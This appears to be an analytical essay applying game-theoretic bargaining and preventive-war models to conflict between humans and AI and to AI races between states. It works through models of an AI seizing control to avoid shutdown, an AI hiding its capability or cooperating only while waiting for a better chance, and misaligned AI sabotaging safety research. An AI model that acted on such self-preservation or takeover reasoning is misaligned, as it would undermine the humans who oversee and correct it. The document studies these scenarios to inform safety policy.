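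Two papers give reasons to expect this problem between humans and AI. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, points out that benchmark scores don't translate into a chance of winning a conflict, and that there are no earlier conflicts to learn from. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, adds that if humans would halt a highly capable AI, even a well-aligned one has a reason to hide its capability.

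The proposer must also be able to ask for small concessions. Suppose each side's chance of winning a fight equals its share of power, and the smallest possible concession is 0.01. The responder would concede at most 0.005, so it would fight rather than concede 0.01. The proposer doesn't want a fight either, so the division stays the same. The large minimum concession protects the responder here, but it can cause a war when one side is dissatisfied, meaning that it would rather fight than keep the present division forever.

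In the offense-dominant example, a proposer with 0.7 of the power has an 80 percent chance of winning and is dissatisfied. The responder would give up about 0.01 to avoid a fight, but if the smallest possible concession is 0.1, both sides prefer to fight. Fearon finds that when the sides are patient and the units are indivisible, war occurs at moderate imbalances of power, but not when power is roughly equal or extremely unequal.

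A sudden jump in the odds can have the same effect. Fearon gives the example of strategic territory such as the Golan Heights, where a small concession could greatly strengthen the other side. A dissatisfied proposer might promise not to use its new advantage, but it would have a strong incentive to break the promise, so the responder may fight rather than concede anything.

In that model, even a tiny jump in the odds can cause a war if the sides are patient enough. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains that a one-time loss from fighting becomes negligible compared with an endless future. If war instead destroys a fraction d of all future benefits, the jump has to be at least d/(1 − d) to make war certain. If war destroys 20 percent, for example, the jump has to be at least 25 percentage points. Small jumps are therefore a weak reason to predict war, but a concession that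 let one side disable the other's defenses might cause a large enough jump.

The model also leaves out gains in strength that come from outside the bargain. In the model, the odds of winning a fight change only when the division changes, so the proposer controls how fast it gains strength. If AI systems become stronger through research that continues regardless of what the two sides agree, small concessions may no longer be enough to prevent a fight.

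### Gradual encroachment in history

The idea of gaining power slice by slice is older than the bargaining model. *Salami Tactics*, a study of how states expand without starting a major war, reports that the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi used the image in the late 1940s to describe how he had defeated domestic rivals. The study focuses on the fait accompli, in which a state changes the situation without asking and leaves its rival to accept the change or try to reverse it. The proposer's demands in the model work the same way.

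One of its cases is the American takeover of Florida from Spain. The United States annexed the district around Baton Rouge in 1810, after rebels seized the Spanish fort there, and the district around Mobile in 1813. In 1818 General Andrew Jackson captured all but one of the remaining Spanish forts. Spain was trying to hold on to a collapsing empire and could not risk a war, so in 1819 it agreed to give up Florida. In return it got a fixed border between the United States and Spanish Mexico. Six years later the American government was trying to move that border.

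As in the model, Spain preferred each loss to a war. But Spain was becoming weaker mainly because of civil war at home and rebellions in South America, so its earlier losses in Florida weren't the main cause of the later ones. American leaders also tried hard to make their aims look limited, for example by blaming private adventurers for several of the seizures. The responder in the model gives way knowing that more demands will follow, but it is unclear whether Spain knew this.

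*Salami Tactics* reports the political scientist Dan Altman's finding that since the First World War, states have been about nine times as likely to gain territory by fait accompli as by coercive threat. The Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of Altman's book on 175 attempted conquests between 1918 and 2024, describes small seizures as the main form of conquest today. It adds that miscalculated seizures started many of the wars since 1945, which suggests that real governments often misjudge what the other side will accept.

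Better information doesn't always prevent war either. In the 1930s Britain and France made a series of concessions to Germany while unsure how much Hitler wanted. Powell argues that Britain went to war after it became more certain of his aims, because it would not concede as much as he demanded. In the basic bargaining model, two sides that understood each other this well would have found a demand small enough to avoid war.

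Russia's recent expansion also began with limited seizures. It took control of two regions of Georgia in 2008 and annexed Crimea in 2014, and the United States did not respond with force. When Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Ukraine fought back. Earlier acquiescence therefore did not reliably predict how the victim would respond to a much larger demand.

A more basic problem is that many states don't want everything they could get. *Aims, claims, and the bargaining model of war* (Schultz and Goemans, 2019) studied territorial disputes between 1947 and 2000 and found that the size of a state's claims was only weakly related to its relative power and was unaffected by dramatic changes in power. It concludes that states generally have limited territorial aims, partly because new land and its inhabitants can be expensive to control. If a proposer with half the resource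 wanted only 55 percent, the slide in the first example would stop after ten periods.

### What the model could mean for humans and AI

In a contest between humans and AI systems, the resource might be computing capacity, electricity, money or the authority to act without human approval. Each of these can be useful in itself and can also help its holder in a later dispute. Goldstein suggests that AI systems may care little about territory and more about access to information and parts of the internet. If the two sides value different things, they may be able to trade in ways that benefit both, which is impossible when they divide a single resource that both value equally.

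Fighting doesn't have to be violent. In Mohseni's model, disagreement is whatever happens if the two sides stop cooperating. Humans might withhold labour or computer chips, and AI systems might outbid humans for land and energy. Such a dispute usually ends in a new arrangement, whereas the fight in the bargaining model leaves one side with everything. In work still in progress, Fearon reports very similar results for a version in which a fight produces a new division and the bargaining continues.

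The absence of a fight is weak evidence that a bargain is good for humans. Mohseni points out that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if bargaining failed. Humans may therefore accept an agreement that leaves them worse off than they were before AI, because refusing it would be even worse. In the example with odds equal to shares, the responder makes the best available choice in every period and ends with nothing.

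A model that doesn't let the two sides divide power can make conflict look more likely than it is. In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026), humans choose between trusting an AI and preempting it, and the AI chooses between cooperating and seizing control. If the AI's incentive to confront humans is strong enough, conflict is the only equilibrium. The model gives the AI no option to demand a little more power while remaining at peace, so this result doesn't show that the two sides would fight if they could bargain.

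Goldstein discusses two disputes over sources of power: whether AI systems may improve themselves, and whether humans may switch them off. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise over self-improvement, because even a limited right to it would shift power somewhat. But in the bargaining model, the responder accepts limited shifts. Humans might allow AI systems slightly more computing capacity for self-improvement each year, and each increase might be too small to fight over. An off-switch is harder to divide. Humans could agree to exempt only some systems, but if one exempted system could protect the rest, the odds would jump in the AI systems' favor.

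There also may not be two sides, since AI systems may have no common government. Mohseni notes that if they remain tools, the second party is the people who control them. The bargaining model might then describe how those people gain power over everyone else. The assumption that each side always wants a larger share fails if AI systems care about human welfare, or can get what they want without taking anything humans have.

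Even if all these problems could be solved, a forecast would still need an estimate of the slope b. If the AI side's share of the relevant resources rose from 50 to 60 percent, its chance of winning would rise by 5 percentage points in the defense-dominant example and by 15 in the offense-dominant one. The slope might be steep in a conflict fought mainly through software, because a small lead in computing capacity could be decisive. It might be much flatter if humans could still shut down power stations and chip factories by hand, because even a human side with few other resources would keep a fair chance of winning.

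## Would someone strike before power shifts?

A side that expects to grow weaker may attack while it still has a good chance of winning. Small concessions keep the peace in the basic bargaining model, but they cannot stop AI systems from growing stronger through research. A government that foresees this growth may prefer to fight now, ending a mixed state that both sides would rather have kept.

An attack of this kind is preventive because it is meant to forestall a future shift in power. A preemptive attack is meant to forestall an attack that the attacker believes is imminent. Writers on AI often use "preemptive" for both, but the two have different causes.

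### The commitment problem

War usually destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so some peaceful division should leave both better off. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that such divisions exist under very broad conditions and asked why rational leaders would fail to agree on one. One answer is that each side has reason to misrepresent what it knows about its own strength. The other is the commitment problem, in which a deal both sides prefer to war fails because one side will later gain by breaking it and cannot credibly promise not to.

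An invented example with two periods and no discounting illustrates the problem. The resource is worth 1 in each period, and whoever wins a fight keeps all of it from then on. The declining side would win a fight with probability p1 today and p2 tomorrow. In the simplest version, fighting destroys nothing.

If the declining side fights today, it can expect 2p1. The most the rising side can offer today is the whole resource, which is worth 1. Tomorrow the rising side would win a fight with probability 1 − p2, so it will insist on at least that much and leave at most p2. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + p2 to the declining side, which fights if

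2p1 > 1 + p2

With p2 = 0.2, peace is worth at most 1.2 to the declining side. At p1 = 0.6, fighting is also worth 1.2, so that side is indifferent between fighting and the best possible peace. At p1 = 0.7, fighting is worth 1.4, so the declining side attacks even if the rising side offers it everything today.

The rising side could make a better offer if its promises were credible. Suppose p1 is 0.7 and fighting destroys 5 percent of the resource. Fighting today is then worth 1.33 to the declining side and 0.57 to the rising side. Both would prefer a lasting 70–30 split, which gives them 1.4 and 0.6. But tomorrow the rising side could get 0.76 by fighting, so it would not accept 0.3. The declining side foresees this and attacks today. Peace becomes possible if fighting destroys more than about 9 percent, because the rising side would then lose enough by fighting tomorrow that it can credibly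 promise the declining side a larger share.

A myopic version of the declining side would not strike. If fighting destroys nothing, a fight is worth 0.7 to it today, so it accepts a 70 percent share and ignores what comes next. The rising side offers this share today and cuts it to 20 percent tomorrow. The myopic side ends up with 0.9 instead of the 1.4 it would have gotten by fighting. The declining side attacks only if its discount factor is above 0.6. Patience therefore causes the attack here, whereas it slowed the loss of power in the basic bargaining model.

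Some disputes seem to allow no compromise because nobody can divide the thing in dispute, such as an off-switch for AI systems. Powell argues that these are commitment problems too. The two sides could draw lots, giving each the same chance of winning as in a war, and avoid the losses from fighting. Both would gain on average, but the loser might refuse to accept the result.

### How fast power has to shift

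The two-period example is a simple case of a condition that Powell derives for long-running disputes. Let M1 and M2 be what the rising and declining sides could each secure by fighting now, M1′ what the rising side could secure by fighting one period later, and B the value of the whole resource over time. Peace cannot last if

δM1′ − M1 > B − (M1 + M2)

The left-hand side is the growth in the rising side's power over one period, and the right-hand side is what a fight would destroy. When the sides are very patient, this is the threshold given earlier for a sudden jump in the odds. If war destroys a fraction d of everything, the rising side's chance of winning has to grow by more than d/(1 − d) in one period, which is 25 percentage points when d is 20 percent.

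A period is the time between one chance to renegotiate and the next, so the speed of the shift matters as well as its total size. If the declining side's chances fall from 70 to 20 percent in one step, war is certain. The same fall spread over five steps of 10 points each never meets the condition, because the rising side can compensate its rival a little at a time.

The condition can hold even if the shift doesn't end in total control by one side. For example, it would hold if the human side's chances fell from 80 to 40 percent in one step and then stayed there. An attractor model might correctly predict that power would settle at this balance if nobody fought, but still be wrong about the outcome because humans attacked before then. Judging such a forecast therefore requires checking the path as well as the end point.

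Preemptive attacks fit the same condition. Suppose two equally strong sides each win 65 percent of the time if they strike first, and war destroys 20 percent of the resource they are dividing. Striking first is then worth 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 of the resource to either side. No division can give both sides 0.52, so at least one always prefers to strike. If striking first raised the odds only to 60 percent, it would be worth 0.48, and an equal split would satisfy both. Powell explains that choosing to bargain shifts power because it gives the opponent the chance to strike first.

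Powell also describes a motive for war that requires no shift in power. A state may fight to end the expense of keeping a rival in check. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote that if the cost of deterring the Soviet Union continued indefinitely, it "would either drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship, though the United States did not attack. Suppose humans had to spend 30 percent of their resources forever on guarding against AI systems. They would keep 70 percent, but a fight that they had a 90 percent chance of winning and that destroyed 20 percent of their resources would be worth 72 percent on average. A mixed state that depends on constant vigilance could therefore fail even if the balance of power never moved.

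### Humanity as the declining side

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein treats humanity as the declining power and AI systems as the rising one. He considers AI systems that have goals that conflict with human goals, can reason strategically and are about as powerful as humans. If a war destroys 20 percent of the resources, a side with an even chance of winning expects to get 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the original resources by fighting, and a side with a 70 percent chance expects 0.56. Each side prefers war if the present division gives it less than it expects to get by fighting.

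Goldstein gives several reasons to expect the odds to change quickly. AI systems improve as developers use more data and computing power, and some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew. AI systems may also speed up AI research, so each improvement brings the next one sooner. A fast change is dangerous partly because the declining side has less time to find allies or reach a compromise.

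These are reasons to expect AI systems to become more capable, but the model requires their odds of victory to grow. If they became much better at science while humans kept control of electricity and chip factories, those odds might barely change. The odds could also jump without any new capability, for example if a government connected existing systems to its weapons. Humanity would also have to act as one side, but a company that earns money from AI systems would bear much of the cost of attacking them and get only a small part of the benefit.

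Goldstein also considers whether the two sides could keep a war limited once it begins. If both sides hold back, each gets 0.4, and if both fight a total war, each gets 0.1. If only one side holds back, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, each side should hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to do so. Human enemies have often formed this expectation through shared conventions, such as not using nuclear weapons. Goldstein doubts that humans and AI systems would have enough in common for such conventions to work.

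The side that is gaining power usually benefits from waiting. An AI system that expected to become stronger would have reason to cooperate for now, whatever its goals, so its good behaviour would be weak evidence of what it would do later. It might strike first, however, if it expected humans to attack soon.

### An AI that fears being shut down

In *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, it is the AI that loses by waiting. Its strength never changes, but in every period humans may shut it down for good. The AI earns 1 in each period while it runs, and s is the chance of a shutdown. It can seize control at a one-time cost C, after which it earns 1 in every later period. The model assumes that a takeover always succeeds. The two options are worth

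cooperating: 1/(1 − δ(1 − s))

seizing control: δ/(1 − δ) − C

If the discount factor δ is 0.99 and the shutdown risk s is 1 percent per period, cooperating is worth about 50 to the AI and seizing control is worth 99 − C, where C is the cost of a takeover. The AI seizes control if C is less than about 49 periods' earnings. If a takeover is free, the AI seizes control only if δ is above 1/(1 + √s), which is about 0.91 for a 1 percent risk. At δ = 0.5, it would not seize control even if a takeover were free and the shutdown risk were 50 percent. A myopic AI doesn't strike for the same reason that the myopic side doesn't in the two-period example.

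*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* then adds the humans' choice between trust and shutdown, with mostly verbal payoffs:

| | AI cooperates | AI fights |
|---|---|---|
| Humans trust | Both do well | Humans do very badly; AI gets the value of seizing control |
| Humans strike first | Humans do moderately well; AI gets 0 | Both do badly |

Peace can be an equilibrium only if the AI would lose by seizing control, since humans who expect an attack strike first.

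This conclusion depends on holding the shutdown risk fixed, but the risk should be lower if humans trust the AI. Suppose δ is 0.99 and a takeover subtracts 10 from the AI's payoff. With no risk of shutdown, cooperating is worth 100 and seizing control 89, so the AI cooperates. With a 1 percent risk, cooperating is worth only about 50, so the AI attacks. The switch happens at a risk of roughly 1 in 800 per period. Human expectations can therefore be self-confirming. If humans expect cooperation, they leave the AI running, which makes cooperation its best choice. If they expect an attack, they raise the risk of shutdown, which gives the AI a reason to attack. The paper mentions that an expected human attack would strengthen the AI's motive, but leaves this effect out of its calculations.

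The assumption that takeovers always succeed also matters. If a failed attempt means permanent shutdown, an AI facing the 1 percent risk and a takeover cost of 10 needs at least a 61 percent chance of success to justify attacking. If that chance would rise from 70 percent now to 100 percent a period later, the AI would do better to wait, since attacking now is worth about 59 and attacking later about 88.

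### States that fear a rival's superintelligence

Governments may also fear each other's AI projects, most of all those that could produce superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. A state that had it might be able to dominate every other state. That state could promise beforehand to share the benefits and leave its rivals alone, but once it was dominant nobody could hold it to that promise. The rivals are the declining side, and they may want to act before the project succeeds.

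Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that this fear could keep the peace. They expect states to sabotage any bid for AI dominance, because a project that succeeded would threaten its rivals and one that escaped its developers' control would threaten everyone. Since sabotaging a project is easier than protecting it, no state should expect to finish one. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and regard it as the default among the leading AI powers.

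Threatening sabotage creates different incentives from nuclear deterrence. A state that retaliates after a nuclear attack cannot undo the damage, so its enemy may doubt that it would retaliate. Sabotage can prevent the loss, so the threat is more credible, but the state may also be tempted to act without warning. Carrying out the threat would be a preventive attack.

The threat is also more credible at some stages of a project than at others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival's success would do a state 100 units of harm, that sabotage would work half the time, and that attempting it would do the state 20 units of harm, including the risk of retaliation. Sabotage is then worthwhile only if the project has more than a 40 percent chance of succeeding. An early project with a 10 percent chance could continue undisturbed, and by the time its chances reached 40 percent, it might be too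 late to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the standoff has to be maintained. States have to be able to see each other's projects and communicate how they would respond, and rumours that a rival is making its project invulnerable could destabilise the standoff.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind calls for the United States to build superintelligence first also make a race likely to cause war. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. The paper argues that a rival would hold back from attacking only if it didn't understand the stakes, didn't know how far the American project had got, or thought it could still win. If the rival didn't understand the stakes, there would be no reason to race. It is unlikely to be unaware of the progress of such a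 large project. And for it to think it could still win, the race would have to be so close that there was no time for safety work.

One model treats the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers restraint if the other also restrains itself. Mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a race is worth 1. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then restrain itself if it thinks its rival is more than 1/9 likely to do so. This threshold is low because a state gains so little by racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9, the threshold would rise to 1/2, and if it were worth more than 10, each state would race whatever the other did.

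Katzke and Futerman give their own example, in which fear outweighs restraint. The United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. It also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States doesn't, which it considers equally bad. It therefore builds superintelligence, but would stop if it thought China's chance was below 10 percent.

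The May 2026 draft of Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* presents a more pessimistic model. "Preemption" here means deploying a system before a rival does, not attacking the rival. Two developers each decide whether to deploy first. If the system is safe, the first to deploy gets a prize V, and if it isn't, there is a catastrophe in which each developer loses D.

Suppose the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, V is 20, D is 100 and deploying costs 10. Going first is worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 − 10 = −14. Letting the rival go first is worth −0.2 × 100 = −20. Each developer therefore prefers to go first, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. If D rises to 1,000, the payoffs become −194 and −200, and going first is still better by 6. A developer loses D in a catastrophe whoever causes it, so D cancels out of the decision.

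A developer that thinks it is safer than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If it thinks the rival's system has only a 70 percent chance of being safe, the advantage of going first grows from 6 to 16 when D is 100, and to 106 when D is 1,000, so in this case a worse catastrophe speeds up the race.

The cancellation holds only if the rival is certain to deploy when the developer waits. Suppose instead that both systems are equally safe and that, if the developer waits, the rival might hold back too, so that nobody deploys. With D at 100, going first is better only if the rival is more than 70 percent likely to deploy. With D at 1,000, that threshold rises to 97 percent, so a larger catastrophe now discourages racing. Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which a large enough risk likewise makes mutual restraint stable. Tan replies that their model describes the choice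 before a race begins, while the preemption model describes a race already under way. The disagreement is therefore about whether a rival that has started can still stop.

In Tan's model, developers also cannot interfere with each other. If rivals could stop nine out of ten attempts to deploy, going first would be worthwhile only for a prize above 125, rather than 12.5 as in the original example. So sabotage could discourage a race even when the risk of a shared catastrophe does not, but only if states are willing to carry it out.

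### Why a preventive war may not happen

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take the danger of preventive war seriously but give several reasons to doubt that it will happen. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might fail to stop a rival's programme. The leading AI powers, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either starting a war over research that looks harmless.

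A government that doesn't believe the trend behaves as if it were myopic, which protects the peace. This protection could disappear quickly if leaders ignored the trend for years and were then convinced by a dramatic result. They would see their expected position worsen all at once, with no earlier agreement to soften the change. Some policymakers already seem to take the stakes seriously. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, and Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying that whoever wins AI wins. But a government can want to win a technology race without believing that the loser would be at the winner's mercy.

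Nuclear deterrence is a stronger objection. Powell's condition for certain war requires the chance of winning to shift by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the stakes that war would destroy. If d is more than half, the required shift is over 100 percentage points, so no shift in the odds could make war certain. A full nuclear war would probably destroy at least that much.

Katzke and Futerman reply that a state might expect to keep a limited attack limited. Suppose its leaders think such an attack has a 10 percent chance of starting a war that destroys 90 percent of everything, and otherwise destroys nothing. The expected loss is then 9 percent, so a power shift of about 10 points would be enough to motivate an attack. This calculation overstates the appeal of a limited attack, which might only delay the rival's programme instead of settling the contest. But the strength of nuclear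 deterrence does depend on how likely leaders think escalation is. Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think states might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very quickly.

The historical record fits both views. Israel attacked an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not attack it. Iraq was much less able to retaliate than China and its possible allies, so the two governments may have decided differently because of how much harm they expected from a war. The two cases don't show whether a government would accept greater harm to stop a rival from gaining lasting dominance.

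A leader may also attack even when war would leave the country as a whole worse off. In another of Powell's models, the ruling faction decides whether to go to war. Suppose that whichever faction rules keeps 80 percent of the country's resources, and that the current rulers have a 50 percent chance of staying in power in peacetime but 90 percent after a victory. The country has an 80 percent chance of winning a war, and war would destroy 10 percent of the resources. Fighting is then worth about 0.53 to the rulers, while peace is worth only 0.5, even if the other country gives up everything. Deterrence may fail against such rulers unless a war would threaten them personally.

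### What would count against each prediction

Most of these predictions are conditional, so a period without attacks does not refute them by itself. A useful test needs evidence about what the actors expected and what options they had.

| Prediction | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| A declining side attacks before a large, fast shift (Fearon, Powell) | A side expects such a shift, thinks it could win cheaply now and has no binding guarantee, but lets the shift happen |
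| Rapid AI progress makes war between humans and AI likely (Goldstein) | AI capabilities grow quickly but the odds in a conflict hardly change, or an agreement survives a large change in the odds |
| A patient AI with conflicting goals seizes control to avoid shutdown (the confrontation model) | Such an AI has a cheap and reliable opportunity, expects no better one later, and still accepts the risk of shutdown |
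| The threat of sabotage prevents bids for AI dominance (Hendrycks and colleagues) | A state continues such a bid in plain view of capable rivals, whether they leave it alone or try to stop it and fail |
| States prefer mutual restraint to racing alone (Katzke and Futerman) | A state races although it is confident that its rival has stopped |
| A shared catastrophe does not slow a race under way (Tan) | A developer expects an equally risky rival to deploy first and holds back because the catastrophe would be so large |
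| Disbelief and nuclear weapons make preventive war unlikely (Rendall and colleagues) | A nuclear-armed state goes to war to stop another's AI programme while its leaders still doubt that superintelligence is possible |

The third test is especially difficult because an AI that has given up on seizing control behaves just like one that is waiting for a better chance. Researchers would need evidence about an AI's reasoning as well as its actions.

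Disbelief and nuclear deterrence both predict peace for now, but their predictions diverge as leaders take superintelligence more seriously. If disbelief is restraining governments, threats against rivals' AI projects should become more common. If nuclear weapons are restraining them, nuclear powers should remain cautious toward each other, while a country without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally would be in more danger if it took the lead.

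## Can the sides bind themselves?

A rising side that cannot credibly promise restraint may provoke an attack, so it has a reason to limit its own future choices. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that such limits can also be a source of strength, because a bargainer's power over an adversary may depend on "the power to bind oneself". Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 for paying more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now leave the buyer $2,000 worse off than not buying, so a seller who knows about the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

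The seller could defeat the bet by paying the third party a modest sum to cancel it. Schelling suggests betting with many people, who would be expensive to bring into the negotiation. Schelling's buyer wants a better price, whereas a rising power wants to reassure its rival, but in both cases a commitment achieves little if someone can easily undo it.

### Promises, penalties and transfers

The earlier two-period example of the commitment problem, with slightly different numbers, shows the effects of different commitments. The resource is again worth 1 in each period, and the rising side's chance of winning a fight grows from 30 percent today to 80 percent tomorrow. If a fight reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the declining side gets 1.23 by fighting today and at most 1.09 from peace, so it attacks.

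The rising side could promise the declining side a 70 percent share tomorrow, but it would gain 0.6 by breaking the promise, so the declining side has no reason to believe it. A penalty for breaking the promise would make it credible if the penalty were larger than 0.6 and the rising side could not escape it after becoming stronger.

The rising side could also give up the capability to break the promise. Suppose it destroys enough weapons to keep its chance of winning at 30 percent. The declining side could then get 0.6 by fighting tomorrow, so the rising side has to offer it that much. If the declining side also gets a 70 percent share today, peace is worth 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 1.24 to it, slightly more than fighting. It can accept this deal without trusting the rising side's word, as long as it is confident that the rising side can't quickly rebuild.

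### Bargaining over power itself

*Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) shows that transfers like this can always prevent war in a simple model. Two sides with complete information bargain over a territory and over the military capabilities that determine who would win a war. In each of two periods, one side proposes a division of both and the other accepts or fights, and every subgame perfect equilibrium is peaceful.

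The proof shows that whenever an offer would lead to war, the proposer has a better one. It could divide the territory according to today's odds and leave capabilities as they are. The responder would then get what it would win on average in a war today. The most it could lose by waiting is the cost of a war one period later, which matters less to it than the same cost now, so it accepts. The proposer also gets its average winnings, avoids its own cost of war and can keep what the responder saves by not fighting tomorrow. In the example above, this offer is worth 0.66 to the rising side, while war is worth 0.47. A rational proposer would therefore never choose the offer that leads to war. The proof assumes that neither side enjoys taking risks.

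Chadefaux concludes that even a large, rapid shift in power can't explain a war by itself. But in the model, the two sides' agreement sets each side's capabilities in the next period, so it can cancel any shift. For AI, it therefore matters how much of the growth in power an agreement could control. A limit on computer chips, for example, wouldn't cover better algorithms, so AI systems might keep getting stronger on the same hardware.

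The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 fits the model fairly well. After the First World War, the United States planned a navy "second to none", and Britain expected to fall behind. The treaty limited the fleets of five powers, and the United States scrapped 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. Battleships take years to build, so Britain would have had time to respond if the Americans had started again. It is uncertain whether the two countries would otherwise have fought, though Chadefaux quotes officials who took the possibility seriously.

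A French concession in 1914 was much less successful. On 30 July the prime minister, René Viviani, ordered French troops to withdraw 10 kilometres from the German border, which made a surprise attack harder. General Joffre later reversed the order, and Germany declared war on France on 3 August. Troops can march 10 kilometres in a day, so the withdrawal could not reassure Germany for long. It also did nothing to limit Russia's growing army, which worried German leaders more.

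### When the sides cannot trade power

Some capabilities are hard to transfer or divide. A state can't hand over its soldiers' experience, and it can't acquire half of its first nuclear weapon. If the smallest possible concession is too large, the side that makes it may become the one that fears the other's future power. Chadefaux replies that skill and morale win wars only in combination with material things, which states can trade. The reply is plausible for AI systems as long as they need chips and electricity that humans can count.

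Many capabilities, such as computing power, are also valuable in themselves, so a side that gives them up loses that value too. Chadefaux finds that this can cause war if the rising side is less patient than the declining one. In the earlier bargaining model, when each side's odds equalled its share, impatience changed only the speed of the decline. Impatience matters more when a small change in shares causes a large change in the odds.

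Suppose the sides are evenly matched today and each would lose 0.05 by fighting. Tomorrow the rising side will win 62 percent of fights if it holds 35 percent of the resource today, and 80 percent if it holds 45 percent. If both sides have a discount factor of 0.9, a deal giving the rising side 35 percent is worth about 0.95 to each, compared with 0.90 from fighting. But if the rising side cares only about today, it insists on at least 45 percent, because fighting today is worth 0.45 to it. The declining side would then get about 0.69 from a deal, which is less than the 0.90 it expects from fighting, so it fights. An AI company that needs revenue this year might therefore be a more dangerous rising power than an AI system that can wait.

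A concession to one rival can also weaken a state against another. Suppose a state lies between two neighbours that have no contact with each other. If it disarms enough to reassure one, it will lose 80 percent of fights with the other. If it fights the first neighbour instead, it might win and grow stronger, and its average chance of losing to the other is only 48 percent. In Chadefaux's model, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a territory worth 1 at stake with each neighbour, the state chooses war if war's combined cost to both sides is below about 0.29. Similarly, the United States might refuse to limit its AI systems, even to keep humans in control, if the limit would leave it weaker than China. Chadefaux leaves out alliances, which might solve this problem or make it worse.

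Domestic opponents can punish leaders so severely for making concessions that leaders won't make them. In 1930 a gunman shot the Japanese prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, who had signed another naval treaty that many in the army and on the political right considered a betrayal. In 1934 Japan announced that it would leave the Washington treaty. A rival therefore has to consider both whether the present leaders are sincere and who might govern next.

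### Rights and payments for AI systems

Commitments between humans and AI systems are unusual because a developer can retrain, copy or delete its AI. An AI can't bind itself if someone else can rewrite it, and it can't sue a developer that breaks a promise.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. It starts from a game in which each side gets 3,000 if they leave each other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

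A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because after a successful takeover there might be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be deleted would be enough. Such a right benefits AI systems but leaves humans worse off, so humans would be tempted to withdraw it. It may also be impossible to set at a useful level. Suppose a lone attack is worth 3,999 to humans instead of 5,000. To stop an AI from fighting back, the right would have to be worth more than 1,000 to it, but humans would then keep less than the 3,000 they get by leaving the AI alone.

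Small trades are easier to enforce. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could award damages if either side failed to deliver. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades both have earned more than the 5,000 from a lone attack. Trade could continue even if AI systems were better than humans at everything. An AI short of computing power might pay people to maintain its servers, freeing that power for something more valuable. But if it were short of energy, which humans also need, it might prefer to do without people.

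Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and expect that including it would only increase the number of trades needed. But an endless series of such trades is worth 3/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor per trade. This exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994, so if the sides are less patient than that, no number of trades is enough. The threshold corresponds to a yearly discount factor of about 0.80 with one trade a day, or about 0.993 with one a month.

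Even when trade is worth more than a lone attack, each side will still attack if it expects the other to. If trade is worth 5,001 in total, a side should attack unless it is at least 99.9 percent sure that the other will trade. If trade is worth 10,000, a one in six chance that the other will trade is enough to justify trading. Salib and Goldstein accept that mutual trade and mutual attack are both equilibria, and suggest that granting rights could signal that humans intend to cooperate.

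AI systems could use what they earn to become stronger, and a very powerful AI might no longer have any reason to trade. Salib and Goldstein would therefore deny AI systems rights to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. These limits resemble Chadefaux's transfers because they affect the power to break the agreement, while the contracts alone only increase what a side would lose by breaking it.

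Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes payments to misaligned AI systems that are too weak to take over but could help or hinder a stronger successor. In return, the AI would reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research and report security flaws. The developer would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represent the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow with a third party until researchers had better tools for judging whether the AI had kept its side of the deal.

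A small offer can be enough for a deal with an early AI because the AI is weak. Suppose control of the future is worth 100 to it, and it has a 1 percent chance of getting that control. Trying to take over is then worth 1 to it, while an offer worth 5 that it thinks is 30 percent likely to be honored is worth 1.5. If its chance of taking over were 50 percent, trying would be worth 50, and it would refuse even an offer of everything, which would be worth only 30 at the same credibility.

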